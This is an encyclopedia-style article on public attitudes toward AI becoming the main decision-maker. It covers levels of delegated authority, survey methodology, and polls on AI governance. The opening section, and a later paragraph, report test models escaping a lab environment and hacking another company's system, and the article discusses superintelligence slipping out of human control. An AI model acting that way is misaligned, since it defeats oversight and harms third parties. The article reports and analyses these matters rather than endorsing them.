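# Public attitudes toward AI taking over from humans as the main decision-maker

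## What it means for AI to outrank humans in decisions

Public attitudes toward AI authority are people's views about artificial intelligence (AI) making decisions that humans now make. These decisions range from a single public policy, such as how a city spends its money, to the direction of society. Researchers study these attitudes mainly through opinion surveys and through experiments that record whether people follow an AI system's advice. Three responses recur: deference (AI should decide, or would decide better than humans), rejection of AI's authority, and a preference for AI that assists while humans decide. Some writers extend the third into symbiosis, a lasting partnership in which humans and machines depend on each other.

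By late 2026 the subject was no longer hypothetical, because AI agents, programs that carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one, were doing work that takes people hours. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help in October, up from 23% in March, though it adds that its researchers still supply direction and judgement (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). Agents have also acted outside the scope their operators set. In July OpenAI disclosed that two test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*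 mentions similar, less severe incidents elsewhere. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on competition and liability, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new regulation (TimesLIVE, 2026, *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. *National Review*, quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, was sceptical of the calls, suspecting that regulation would entrench the companies already in front.

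### Four levels of authority

Engineers have graded how much authority machines hold for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation that car makers and regulators use today. Four levels are enough for public decisions, and a city budget can illustrate all of them. Suppose a city expects a $12 million shortfall next year and must either close two branch libraries or put off its road repairs.

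Under *assistance*, AI informs or advises, and a human makes the decision. For example, a program forecasts a city's tax receipts, estimates what each budget cut would save and recommends closing the libraries. The council debates the recommendation and votes to put off road repairs instead, without having to justify rejecting the program's advice.

Under *supervised delegation*, AI makes the decision, and a human can review and overrule it. The program now sets the budget, which takes effect after thirty days unless the council votes it down. Nothing used to happen until the councillors acted, but now the libraries close unless they intervene. How much power the council keeps depends on the terms of the review. It keeps a good deal if it has thirty days and needs only a simple majority to reject the budget. It keeps very little if it has two days to review several thousand budget lines and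 needs a two-thirds vote, even though the formal arrangement is the same.

Under *full delegation*, AI makes the decisions in some domain and no human can veto them. If a council delegates its budget to a program in this way, the program can close the libraries even if every councillor objects. The program has the final say, meaning the power to settle a decision against the wishes of the other party. The council loses all power over the budget, but it still writes the bylaws and appoints the police chief, and it may be able to end the arrangement before next year's budget.

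*AI dominance* is the condition in which AI systems, not humans, make most of the decisions that shape society. The city budget is then one of thousands of decisions made by AI, and other systems set the national grant the city depends on, the tax rules it works under and the curriculum in its schools. Unlike assistance and the two kinds of delegation, which describe who settles a given decision, dominance describes how decisions are divided between AI and humans across a whole society. A country could therefore reach it through many modest delegations without ever voting on the overall change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists societal disempowerment among the harms of autonomous AI that may build up gradually.

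Published scales divide power between humans and AI differently, and the same label can describe nearly opposite arrangements. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, which is close to assistance. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or a risk that needs approval. An observer can only watch. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside this one, the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a human calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the human and the agent leads.

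The word "user" can also mislead. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, as when a general chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent, so an agent can be closely supervised without any human involved in the decision. Supervised delegation, as defined above, requires a human who can overrule the AI. The published scale that most closely matches these definitions is in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications. Its four levels run from pure assistance, through systems whose automatic decisions users can correct or override, to "human-out-of-the-loop". It has no equivalent of dominance because it assesses each application separately.

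### Capability, trust, authority, legitimacy and control

When a pollster asks about AI "taking over", respondents may take it to mean that AI is more capable than people, that people trust it, that it holds authority, that its authority is legitimate, or that it is beyond human control. The city's budget program can be more capable than people without being trusted, be trusted without holding authority, hold authority that isn't legitimate, or hold legitimate authority and still be under human control.

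A program that has forecast a city's tax receipts more accurately than the finance office for five years running is more capable at that task, but residents may still distrust it, perhaps because the vendor will not explain how it works. In a second city, the councillors trust the program and consult it every week, but the city charter gives it no power to decide anything. In a third, the council gives the program authority over the budget by a single vote, at midnight and without a hearing. Residents who refuse to pay the new parking charges are denying its right to that authority. The program lacks legitimacy, the quality that makes people accept a decision-maker's right to decide even when they dislike the result. In a fourth city, residents approve the same arrangement in a referendum and put up with library closures they hate. The program's authority there is legitimate, although a technician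 at city hall can still switch it off.

AI does not have to move through the list in order. Nobody had given the OpenAI models that broke into another company's system in July any authority over it, and their developer's restrictions had failed to hold them. People can also give authority to a system with very little ability. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. They treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

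Others doubt that the separation holds for the most capable systems. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. (Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals people intended, could escape human control. If they are right, designers can choose how much authority to give a system only while people still understand what it does. The two positions are compatible for the budget program, but they may conflict for a system whose reasoning neither councillors nor engineers can follow.

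AI capability varies by task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a "50% time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR staff member, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Models lag behind on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that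 METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, and that the models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Setting a budget involves both forecasting revenue and choosing how to spend it. Next year's tax receipts will show whose forecast was better, but there is no similar test of whether a library matters more than a smooth road, because that depends on what residents value. So "AI is better at budgets" may be true of the forecast but have no agreed meaning for the spending choices.

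An October 2026 poll shows why it matters which of the five a question concerns. About 8 in 10 US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center that it is extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. This is strong evidence about control but weak evidence about authority, because someone who gave that answer could consistently support the thirty-day budget arrangement, in which AI decides and the council can overrule it. A smaller share, 64%, said AI was developing too fast, so some of those who consider human control important must be content with the pace or have no view of it.

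### Belief, preference and behaviour

Believing that AI would decide better than humans is different from wanting AI to decide. A resident may believe that an AI program would divide public money better than the council, but still want the council to do it because she can vote councillors out. Her neighbour may think the program would decide no better than the council, but prefer it because it can't give jobs to relatives. *Stated deference* means telling a survey either that AI would decide better or that AI should decide, so a figure for it means little unless readers know which of the two the pollster asked about.

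*Reliance* means following AI advice or output in practice, whatever one says about it. A councillor may insist in every interview that humans must decide, then approve the program's draft budget each year without changing a line. Her city is formally at the level of assistance, but in practice the program sets the budget. *Defining AI Agents* attaches a warning about over-reliance to the lowest level of autonomy on the scale by Morris and colleagues, where the human is nominally most in charge. Some people do the reverse, praising a system's accuracy but ignoring its advice.

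Gaps between what people say about AI and how they use it are common. The Los Angeles Times quotes a science teacher in Utah who wants tighter regulation, worries deeply about what AI does to children, and regularly uses it to write assignments. Her views and her behavior don't contradict each other, but a survey of her opinions would give a different impression of her than a log of her working week.

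*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they act. The vast majority of the survey questions it examines, from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, are about what people think. The published research therefore contains much more about people's opinions than about their actions, and one cannot infer the actions from the opinions.

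Deference, rejection and preference for assistance are better understood as responses to a particular question than as types of person. The same resident might, without contradiction, let AI schedule pothole repairs, want it only to advise on libraries, and refuse it any role in the police budget. Dreksler and colleagues find that support for AI varies widely with the domain and the task, as we would expect if many people answer this way. Percentages for separate questions therefore don't show whether the same people defer each time. If 30% defer on one question and 30% on another, the share who defer on both could be anything from zero to 30%, and calculating it requires each person's answers to both questions.

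### Terms for reading a survey

A *random sample* is a group of people selected by chance, with every member of the population having a known probability of being selected. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for a small payment. The *margin of error* is the range around a result that probably contains the figure for the whole population, if random selection is the only source of error. A *survey experiment* gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question or scenario and compares their answers.

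For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many people. With an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and nearly 10 for a subgroup of 100, say the under-30s in the same poll.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so it does not strictly apply to an opt-in panel. Pollsters adjust these panels to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. But people who volunteer for online surveys may still be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, which could skew the results on a question about AI. The margin also doesn't account for the effect of question wording, which can easily be larger.

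A survey experiment can measure that effect directly. Suppose half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the program sets the city budget, and the other half read that it sets the budget and the council can overrule it. If the gap in support between the two groups is larger than chance would produce, it comes from the added clause. This holds even on an opt-in panel, though the size of the gap may differ in the general population.

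## How attitudes to AI authority are measured

A polling firm that wants to know whether residents would accept an AI program setting the city's budget can ask them one question, or have them rate a dozen statements about AI and combine the ratings into a score. It can also repeat its questions every year or two, or run a survey experiment. The best-known of these rating scales include very little about AI's authority to make decisions, so much of the evidence about it comes from single questions.

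### Single questions and attitude scales

A single survey question is cheap to ask, and readers can check its exact wording. Examples include the Associated Press-NORC question on keeping AI under human control and the Rasmussen and IE University questions on giving AI political power. But a single answer doesn't show what the respondent had in mind. The pollster records the same answer whether a resident opposes "letting AI set the city budget" because she distrusts the vendor or because she objects to losing her vote.

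Scales average each respondent's ratings of several statements about one subject, so an odd reading of any one statement matters less. Respondents usually rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers reverse the scores of the negative statements before taking the mean. They then test whether the answers rise and fall together and whether the same pattern appears in new samples, though a scale can pass both tests and still measure something other than attitudes to AI authority.

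Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. It has twelve positive statements, for example that AI has many beneficial applications, and eight negative ones, for example that AI is dangerous, with a separate score for each set. In a later validation study, they confirmed the two-part structure and found that people who distrust corporations view AI more negatively. The scale has no statement about whether AI should make public decisions. The closest statement is that AI might take control of people, which expresses a fear about the future.

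The ATTARI-12, which Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues introduced in 2024, is even less directly about AI authority. Its twelve statements, such as "I am afraid of AI", cover what people think of AI, how they feel about it and whether they want to use it. The answers combine into a single score running from dislike to liking. Half of the statements are negative, so agreeing with everything doesn't produce a high score. A councillor who loves the forecasting program but would never let it decide anything could get the highest possible score.

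The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published in Japan in 2006, comes closest to measuring attitudes to AI authority. One of its fourteen statements expresses hatred of the idea of robots or AI "making judgments about things", and another predicts that robots will dominate society. Agreement with either counts as a negative attitude, which makes little sense for the prediction, because someone who looked forward to robot rule would also agree with it. Most of the other statements concern unease around machines, such as nervousness when standing in front of a robot, so a high total score is poor evidence of opposition to AI authority. When researchers adapted the scale in Britain and Poland, the statements no longer fell into Nomura's original three groups, which is another reason to analyse the responses to each statement separately.

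### Repeated surveys and survey experiments

Researchers track changes in opinion by asking new samples the same questions at intervals. Two such projects are Global Dialogues, an international series that has reached its ninth round, and the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, run by the Sentience Institute, a think tank. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of AIMS. The same questions went to 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023. A supplement with different questions had 1,099 respondents between May and July 2023.

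Nobody took part twice, so the survey tracks the population and not individuals. A five-point rise in support for a policy could mean that five people in a hundred changed their minds, or that fifteen moved toward it and ten moved away. The timing of a change also doesn't establish its cause. ChatGPT came out a few months before the 2023 waves, but too much else happened between 2021 and 2023 to isolate its effect by comparing the two years.

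Over those two years Americans came to attribute more of a mind to AI, to feel more moral concern for it and to feel more threatened by it. In 2023 one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. None of these figures measures whether people want AI to make decisions. Someone who wants to ban smarter-than-human AI might still be happy for a less capable program to set the budget. The figures are also out of date, since they predate the AI agents and the security incidents of 2026. The institute posts updated results on its website.

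Survey experiments can isolate a cause because the researchers vary what people read. Alexander Wuttke and colleagues used one to study AI in government. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

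Describing the AI as autonomous made readers feel more threatened than describing it as sentient did, but it had no effect on which AI policies they supported. Asking people how much they fear AI is therefore a poor substitute for asking what they would allow. Readers also saw the AI as more autonomous when it was described as sentient. If a poll question calls an AI "superintelligent" or "conscious", respondents will probably assume it has other traits too, and different respondents may assume different ones.

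### Seventy-one statements about AI in ten years

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, ranging from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". They asked 1,100 people in Germany to each rate fifteen of these, chosen at random. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and its value (how positive or negative they would consider it if it came true). They also rated the risk to society, but the researchers left this out of the analysis because it correlated so closely with personal risk (0.93).

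Every rating had six steps, which the researchers converted to a scale from −100% to +100%, with steps at −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. The percentages are averages on this scale, so a value of −50.2% for Germans means that their average answer lay near the second most negative step, not that half of them object.

A follow-up paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The table gives the public's four mean ratings for seven of the statements, with the experts' mean value in the last column.

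| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value | Value (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes political decisions | −17.0% | 62.8% | −31.3% | −50.2% | −29.3% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1% | 57.2% | −23.8% | −45.8% | −50.8% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | 42.3% | −29.4% | −43.4% | −80.8% |
| is more intelligent than humans | 17.6% | 49.0% | 4.8% | −22.3% | −3.9% |
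| decides on medical treatments | 29.7% | 45.9% | 5.8% | −15.1% | 38.5% |
| determines how cities and their infrastructure are built | 21.5% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0% | 20.9% | 32.3% | 16.0% | 60.5% |

The public thought it rather unlikely that AI would make political decisions, and considered this very risky, of little use and bad. Only four of the 71 statements received a lower value rating, including that AI is misused by criminals and that it determines warfare.

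Participants rated superior AI intelligence and loss of control over AI as almost equally likely, but they rated loss of control about twice as negatively. They saw a slight benefit in a more intelligent AI and none in an uncontrollable one. Respondents could take a poll question about AI "overtaking" humanity to mean either one, and their interpretation would change the result considerably. Participants' ratings of AI political decision-making were much closer to those for loss of control than to those for superior intelligence.

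Authority alone doesn't explain the low ratings. Participants were mildly positive about AI that determines how cities are built, which is a public decision. In medicine, the value was 16.0% for AI that diagnoses and −15.1% for AI that decides on treatment. Participants seem to have rated the second lower because it gives AI more authority, but treatment also differs from diagnosis in other ways, such as the direct physical danger.

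The statement about political decisions doesn't specify whether a human can overrule the AI. One participant may have pictured a parliament that can strike down the AI's decision by a simple majority, and another a parliament with no say. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether participants were judging supervised or full delegation. Answers to a separate question hint that they may prefer supervision. When asked to choose one main aim for the governance of AI, 45.3% picked human control and supervision, compared with 13.0% for transparency.

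Each person rated only fifteen statements, so about 230 people rated each one. Judging by the spread of the ratings, each value is uncertain by roughly 7 points either way. The difference between political decisions (−50.2%) and loss of control (−45.8%) could therefore easily be chance, unlike the larger difference between political decisions and superior intelligence.

Risk and benefit together predict value almost perfectly at the level of statements, accounting for about 96% of the differences between them. In the simpler of the two models that Brauner and colleagues report, with every figure in percentage points,

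value ≈ 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit.

For political decisions, this gives 1.4 − 31.7 − 22.2 = −52.5, against an observed −50.2. The prediction is −44.3 for loss of control (observed −45.8) and −19.9 for superior intelligence (observed −22.3). The other model includes an interaction between risk and benefit. Its weights are slightly smaller, at 0.490 and 0.672, and it fits equally well. Likelihood and value were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Expecting AI to gain power evidently does not imply endorsing it, so a survey that records only expectations cannot be used to measure preferences.

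Averages are easier to predict than individuals. When Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, they averaged each person's ratings over the fifteen statements that person saw. Risk and benefit explained 82% of the differences in value ratings, and benefit counted about twice as much as risk (weights of 0.703 and 0.361). Among the experts, benefit counted three times as much as risk, and the two together explained only 55% of the differences.

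Brauner and colleagues' data give only weak support to their conclusion that demonstrating benefits is key to more positive attitudes. Participants made 75 ratings in a survey that took a median of 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each. Someone who dislikes a statement on sight may quickly mark it as risky, useless and bad, and the three answers will then agree closely even though none caused the others. The researchers themselves describe the ratings as quick, heuristic judgements.

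On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and their overall value rating was −4.0%, compared with −19.7% for the public. They disliked uncontrollable AI slightly more than the public did but thought it unlikely (−24.2%), whereas the public leaned towards expecting it. The two groups differed most in the table on AI that decides on medical treatments, which the experts welcomed and the public did not.

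The expert sample is small, with 119 people whom the researchers found through their own contacts, recent publications and conferences. Of these, 77 were in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The experts answered in English, while the public answered in German. With about 25 experts per statement, an expert mean could be some 20 points off. The 21-point gap over political decisions is therefore uncertain, but the 54-point gap over medical treatment is too wide for chance alone to explain.

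### Believing that AI is as good as a doctor and wanting to be its patient

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether human-like wording changes people's views of AI. Critics often blame such wording for inflating public beliefs about the technology. The study also pairs a question about competence with one about preference.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered a set of questions, read seven or eight pages of articles about AI, and answered the questions again. Four groups read about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems of the kind Netflix uses, described in either human-like or plain terms. For example,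 the human-like text on language models refers to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain text refers to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 read warnings about catastrophic risks instead.

Two of the questions were about doctors 10 to 20 years from now. In one, participants chose whether human doctors will still be better at managing medical treatment or AI systems will be as good or better. In the other, they chose whether they would still want a human doctor to manage their own treatment or would prefer an AI system. Both questions had an "unsure" option.

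Before reading anything, about 40% of participants in the language-model groups expected AI to match or beat doctors, excluding those who were unsure. About 11% would rather have AI manage their treatment, so most of those who expected AI to do at least as well as a doctor did not choose it for themselves. Depending on which question they asked, a pollster could have reported that four in ten people favour AI doctors or that one in nine do.

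Wording probably accounts for part of that gap. "As good as or better" includes people who expect AI only to match human doctors, and they have no medical reason to switch. Respondents also couldn't choose a human doctor who works with AI, so the large majority who picked the human may include many who would like that option.

Human-like language made no detectable difference to either answer. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. With both technologies combined, the data on belief in AI's medical competence were about five times as probable if the wording had no effect, and the data on preference about six times. Evidence of varying strength favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

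Reading the warnings led participants to rate AI's effect on society clearly less favourably and to have less confidence that testing can make AI safe, but their answers about doctors did not clearly change.

The study covers a single sitting, so years of headlines about AI that "thinks" might still have an effect. The researchers varied the articles but not the questions, so their result doesn't show that pollsters can treat "AI decides" and "officials use AI to decide" as interchangeable. Respondents could well take the second to mean that officials keep the final say.

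### Where survey error comes from

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, whether from politeness or to finish sooner. Suppose 10% of a sample does so, and 20% of the rest want AI to set the city budget. Then 28% will agree that "AI should set the budget", because 10% agree automatically and another 18% mean it. If the same people are given the opposite statement, that humans should set it, 82% will agree. A pollster who used both statements could detect the bias because the two figures add up to 110%, but a pollster who used only one could not. The loss-of-control questions in Hou and colleagues' study are open to this bias, because agreement with any of the statements counts as concern about AI. Scales that mix favorable and unfavorable statements, such as the ATTARI-12, are less prone to it, as are questions that make people choose between two described arrangements.

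What respondents read just before a question can also affect their answers. A pollster might introduce a question about AI in government with "AI systems now outperform human experts at many tasks" or with a chatbot's latest blunder. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, several pages of warnings shifted readers' opinions within an hour, and even neutral explanations of language models left readers slightly more positive about AI's effect on society. A one-sentence introduction is a far weaker influence, although respondents read it immediately before answering.

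Few people have considered whether an AI should govern them, and some of their answers are hard to take literally. In ratings collected by Brauner and colleagues, the German public gave AI that destroys humanity a value of −43.4% and AI that makes political decisions −50.2%. It is more likely that people quickly rated both ideas as bad without comparing them than that they would prefer destruction by AI to government by it. The gap is also small enough to be chance. Experts gave destruction a much lower value (−80.8%) than political decision-making (−29.3%).

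Small changes in a hypothetical also have large effects. Hou and colleagues measured fear of losing control with one set of statements before the reading and a different set after. Average agreement fell in every group, even among those who had just read about catastrophe. The most plausible reason is that the later statements were harder to accept. One earlier statement was that AI can influence people's opinions, while a later one was that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI.

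Brauner and colleagues left the neutral option off their rating scale to encourage decisive answers, so people with no opinion must lean one way. If they lean at random, the average hardly changes, but anyone who converts the ratings into "percent positive" and "percent negative" will count them as having taken sides. Leaving out a middle position that people actually hold distorts the results more. If a question offers only "AI" and "the council", either answer misrepresents a resident who wants the budget program to advise the council.

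Sponsors with a cause rarely need to falsify results, since they can choose the topic, write the introduction and publicise whichever findings suit them. A company that sells budget software and a union of finance clerks could each commission an honest poll in the same city and get opposite headlines. The Sentience Institute has an interest in extending moral concern to new kinds of beings, which helps explain why AIMS has so many questions about AI sentience and rights. That doesn't make its figures wrong. A finding deserves more confidence if it runs against the sponsor's interest or if another pollster reproduces it with different wording.

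Opt-in panels add their own errors. Brauner and colleagues paid participants about one euro each and discarded 254 of the 1,354 because they had not finished, had rushed or had failed an attention check. The researchers matched the sample to the German population on age, gender, region and social status, but everyone in it was a volunteer. Hou and colleagues' participants were mostly young (61% were aged 18 to 39), and nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot.

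News reports usually reduce a poll's uncertainty to one number, the margin of error. For 1,500 respondents and an even split, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500), or about 2.5 percentage points either way. A difference between two polls of this size is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about 3.6 points. Weighting a sample to match the population usually increases both figures.

The margin of error doesn't account for agreement bias, the survey's introduction, missing answer options or the make-up of the panel. If support comes out six points too high because the panel contains too many AI enthusiasts, raising the sample from 1,500 to 15,000 will cut the margin to 0.8 points but won't reduce the six-point error.

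## Support for giving AI the final say

Support for AI rule has ranged from one person in ten to three in four across polls. Most of the figures newspapers repeat come from a Spanish university, an American pollster and a nonprofit that collects public views on AI. Few of their questions clearly describe an AI that no human could overrule, so the answers often show less willingness to defer to AI than the headlines suggest.

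### European surveys, 2019 to 2024

In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University, a private university in Spain, surveyed 2,576 members of an opt-in panel in eight countries. It asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". *European Tech Insights 2019* reports that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour, ranging from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands.

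IE University's announcement, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and a World Economic Forum article based on the survey, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, both presented this as a preference for AI over politicians. But the question doesn't mention politicians, and it leaves open whether anyone could overrule the AI. The 25% is also a little puzzling, since the eight national figures average 29% and only Portugal's is below 25%. Perhaps the overall figure includes people who skipped the question and the national figures don't. About 14% gave no answer to another question in the survey. If the same share skipped this one, 29% of those who answered would be about 25% of everyone surveyed.

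The centre has asked about AI in politics several times since, with a new question each time.

| Year | What respondents judged | Answer counted | Europe | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An AI making important decisions about running the country | In favour | 25% | not asked | not asked |
| 2020 | AI avatars voting in parliament in place of politicians | Excited | 23% | 61% | 21% |
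| 2021 | Fewer members of parliament, with an algorithm taking those seats | In favour | 51% | 75% | 40% |
| 2024 | An AI app that votes in elections for its user | Would trust it | 21% | not asked | not asked |

The European column can't be read as a trend. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2020* (2020) prints the 2020 question in full, and in it the avatars would read people's emails, browsing history and social networks to work out their political views. Respondents had to say whether this excited or worried them, and 45% were very worried. People can favour a proposal without being excited by it, and many who would accept an AI legislator wouldn't want it to read their email.

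The most famous result comes from 2021, when the centre asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would use their data to "maximise your interests". IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) puts support at 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, but 31% in the UK. Most respondents in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were also against. If the sample was split equally, about 250 people answered in each country, so each national figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The European figure of 51% is uncertain by about 2 points, so it doesn't establish that a majority was in favour.

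The question combines two proposals, so a Spaniard who thinks parliament has too many members but has no particular view of algorithms could reasonably have answered "somewhat in favour". Respondents were also told that the algorithm would serve their own interests, which no party can guarantee. The published answers did not include a "don't know" option, although several other questions in the survey had one.

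Even sincere support for giving an algorithm seats in parliament is not support for giving AI the final say, because the human members of a 350-seat parliament can outvote an algorithm with 50 seats. IE University's announcement, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, leaves out this detail.

Another question in the 2021 survey suggests that the parliament result partly reflects how people feel about parliaments. The centre told people that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide on their welfare payments. Only 30% of Europeans chose the AI. In all nine European countries, more people approved of an algorithm in parliament than chose one to decide on their welfare payments. The format may explain part of this gap, because the welfare question made people choose between AI and a human, while the parliament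 question asked only whether they approved.

By 2024 the centre was asking separately about AI with some human supervision and AI that runs fully automatically, and the second option is closer to full delegation. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), 24.5% of Europeans would let a fully automatic system match job seekers with vacancies and 22.8% would let one manage city traffic. Only 12.4% would let one decide who gets welfare and how much, 9.8% would let one decide on immigration visas, and 7.9% would let one decide on parole. All of these shares are much lower than 51%, although the decisions are narrower than those of a national parliament.

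### American voters under 40

Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. They asked whether respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions. Rasmussen's *Toplines* (2025) shows 41% in support, 49% opposed and 10% unsure. The lead for opposition is unlikely to be due to chance. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 34% of all respondents strongly opposed and 20% strongly in support.

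Thirty-six percent of respondents supported revising the Constitution so that an AI determines the rights of individuals and families, including free speech, religious practice and property, while 56% opposed it. Thirty-five percent supported giving an AI control of all the world's largest militaries, and 56% opposed it.

Of the polls in this section, this one comes closest to measuring support for AI dominance, because an AI that controls most public policy makes many of the decisions that shape society. But the policy question leaves unclear whether the remaining lawmakers, the president or the courts could reverse the AI's decisions.

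The introduction to the policy question probably affected the result. It says that progress in AI has led some people to suggest a more influential role for it, so respondents learn that the idea already has supporters. It then says that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. Respondents therefore had government failure in mind when they were asked about replacing the people responsible with AI. Because the question offered no other remedy, such as new elections or tighter anti-corruption laws, respondents who wanted any kind of change had to choose between supporting AI and defending the present lawmakers. The survey also began by asking respondents to rate Donald Trump's performance and say how they voted in 2024, so those who were disappointed in politics had already been thinking about it.

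The condition "if AI continues to improve" removes an obvious objection that current systems make mistakes, but leaves open how good the AI would have to be. One respondent may have imagined a somewhat better chatbot and another a system that never errs. Their support is for those imagined systems, not any that existed in 2025. The pollster's headline, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (Rasmussen Reports, 2025), omits the condition.

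Some of the wording may have reduced support. "Take power away" sounds like a seizure of power, and people may like an AI that "controls" policy less than one that "manages" it. A survey experiment could measure the net effect of the wording.

The other two questions have similar problems. The rights question opens with the statement that many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. In the military question, the AI is given control "with the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war", so respondents who said yes may have been endorsing that purpose. Anyone who doubts that an AI controlling every major army would stick to it has to reject the question's assumption to answer.

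Support was similar for these very different powers, ranging from 41% for public policy to 35% for the world's armies. A third of young voters may really be willing to give AI all three. But the pattern could also come from people who tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, because every question presented AI as the solution to a stated problem and answering "support" always favored AI.

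A high figure was useful to the think tank. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, called the results "stunning" and warned of an "incredibly dangerous trajectory".

### Trusting a chatbot and thinking it would decide better

In 2025, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked people in some 70 countries about AI and government in a series of Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 participants in each round. According to its report *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

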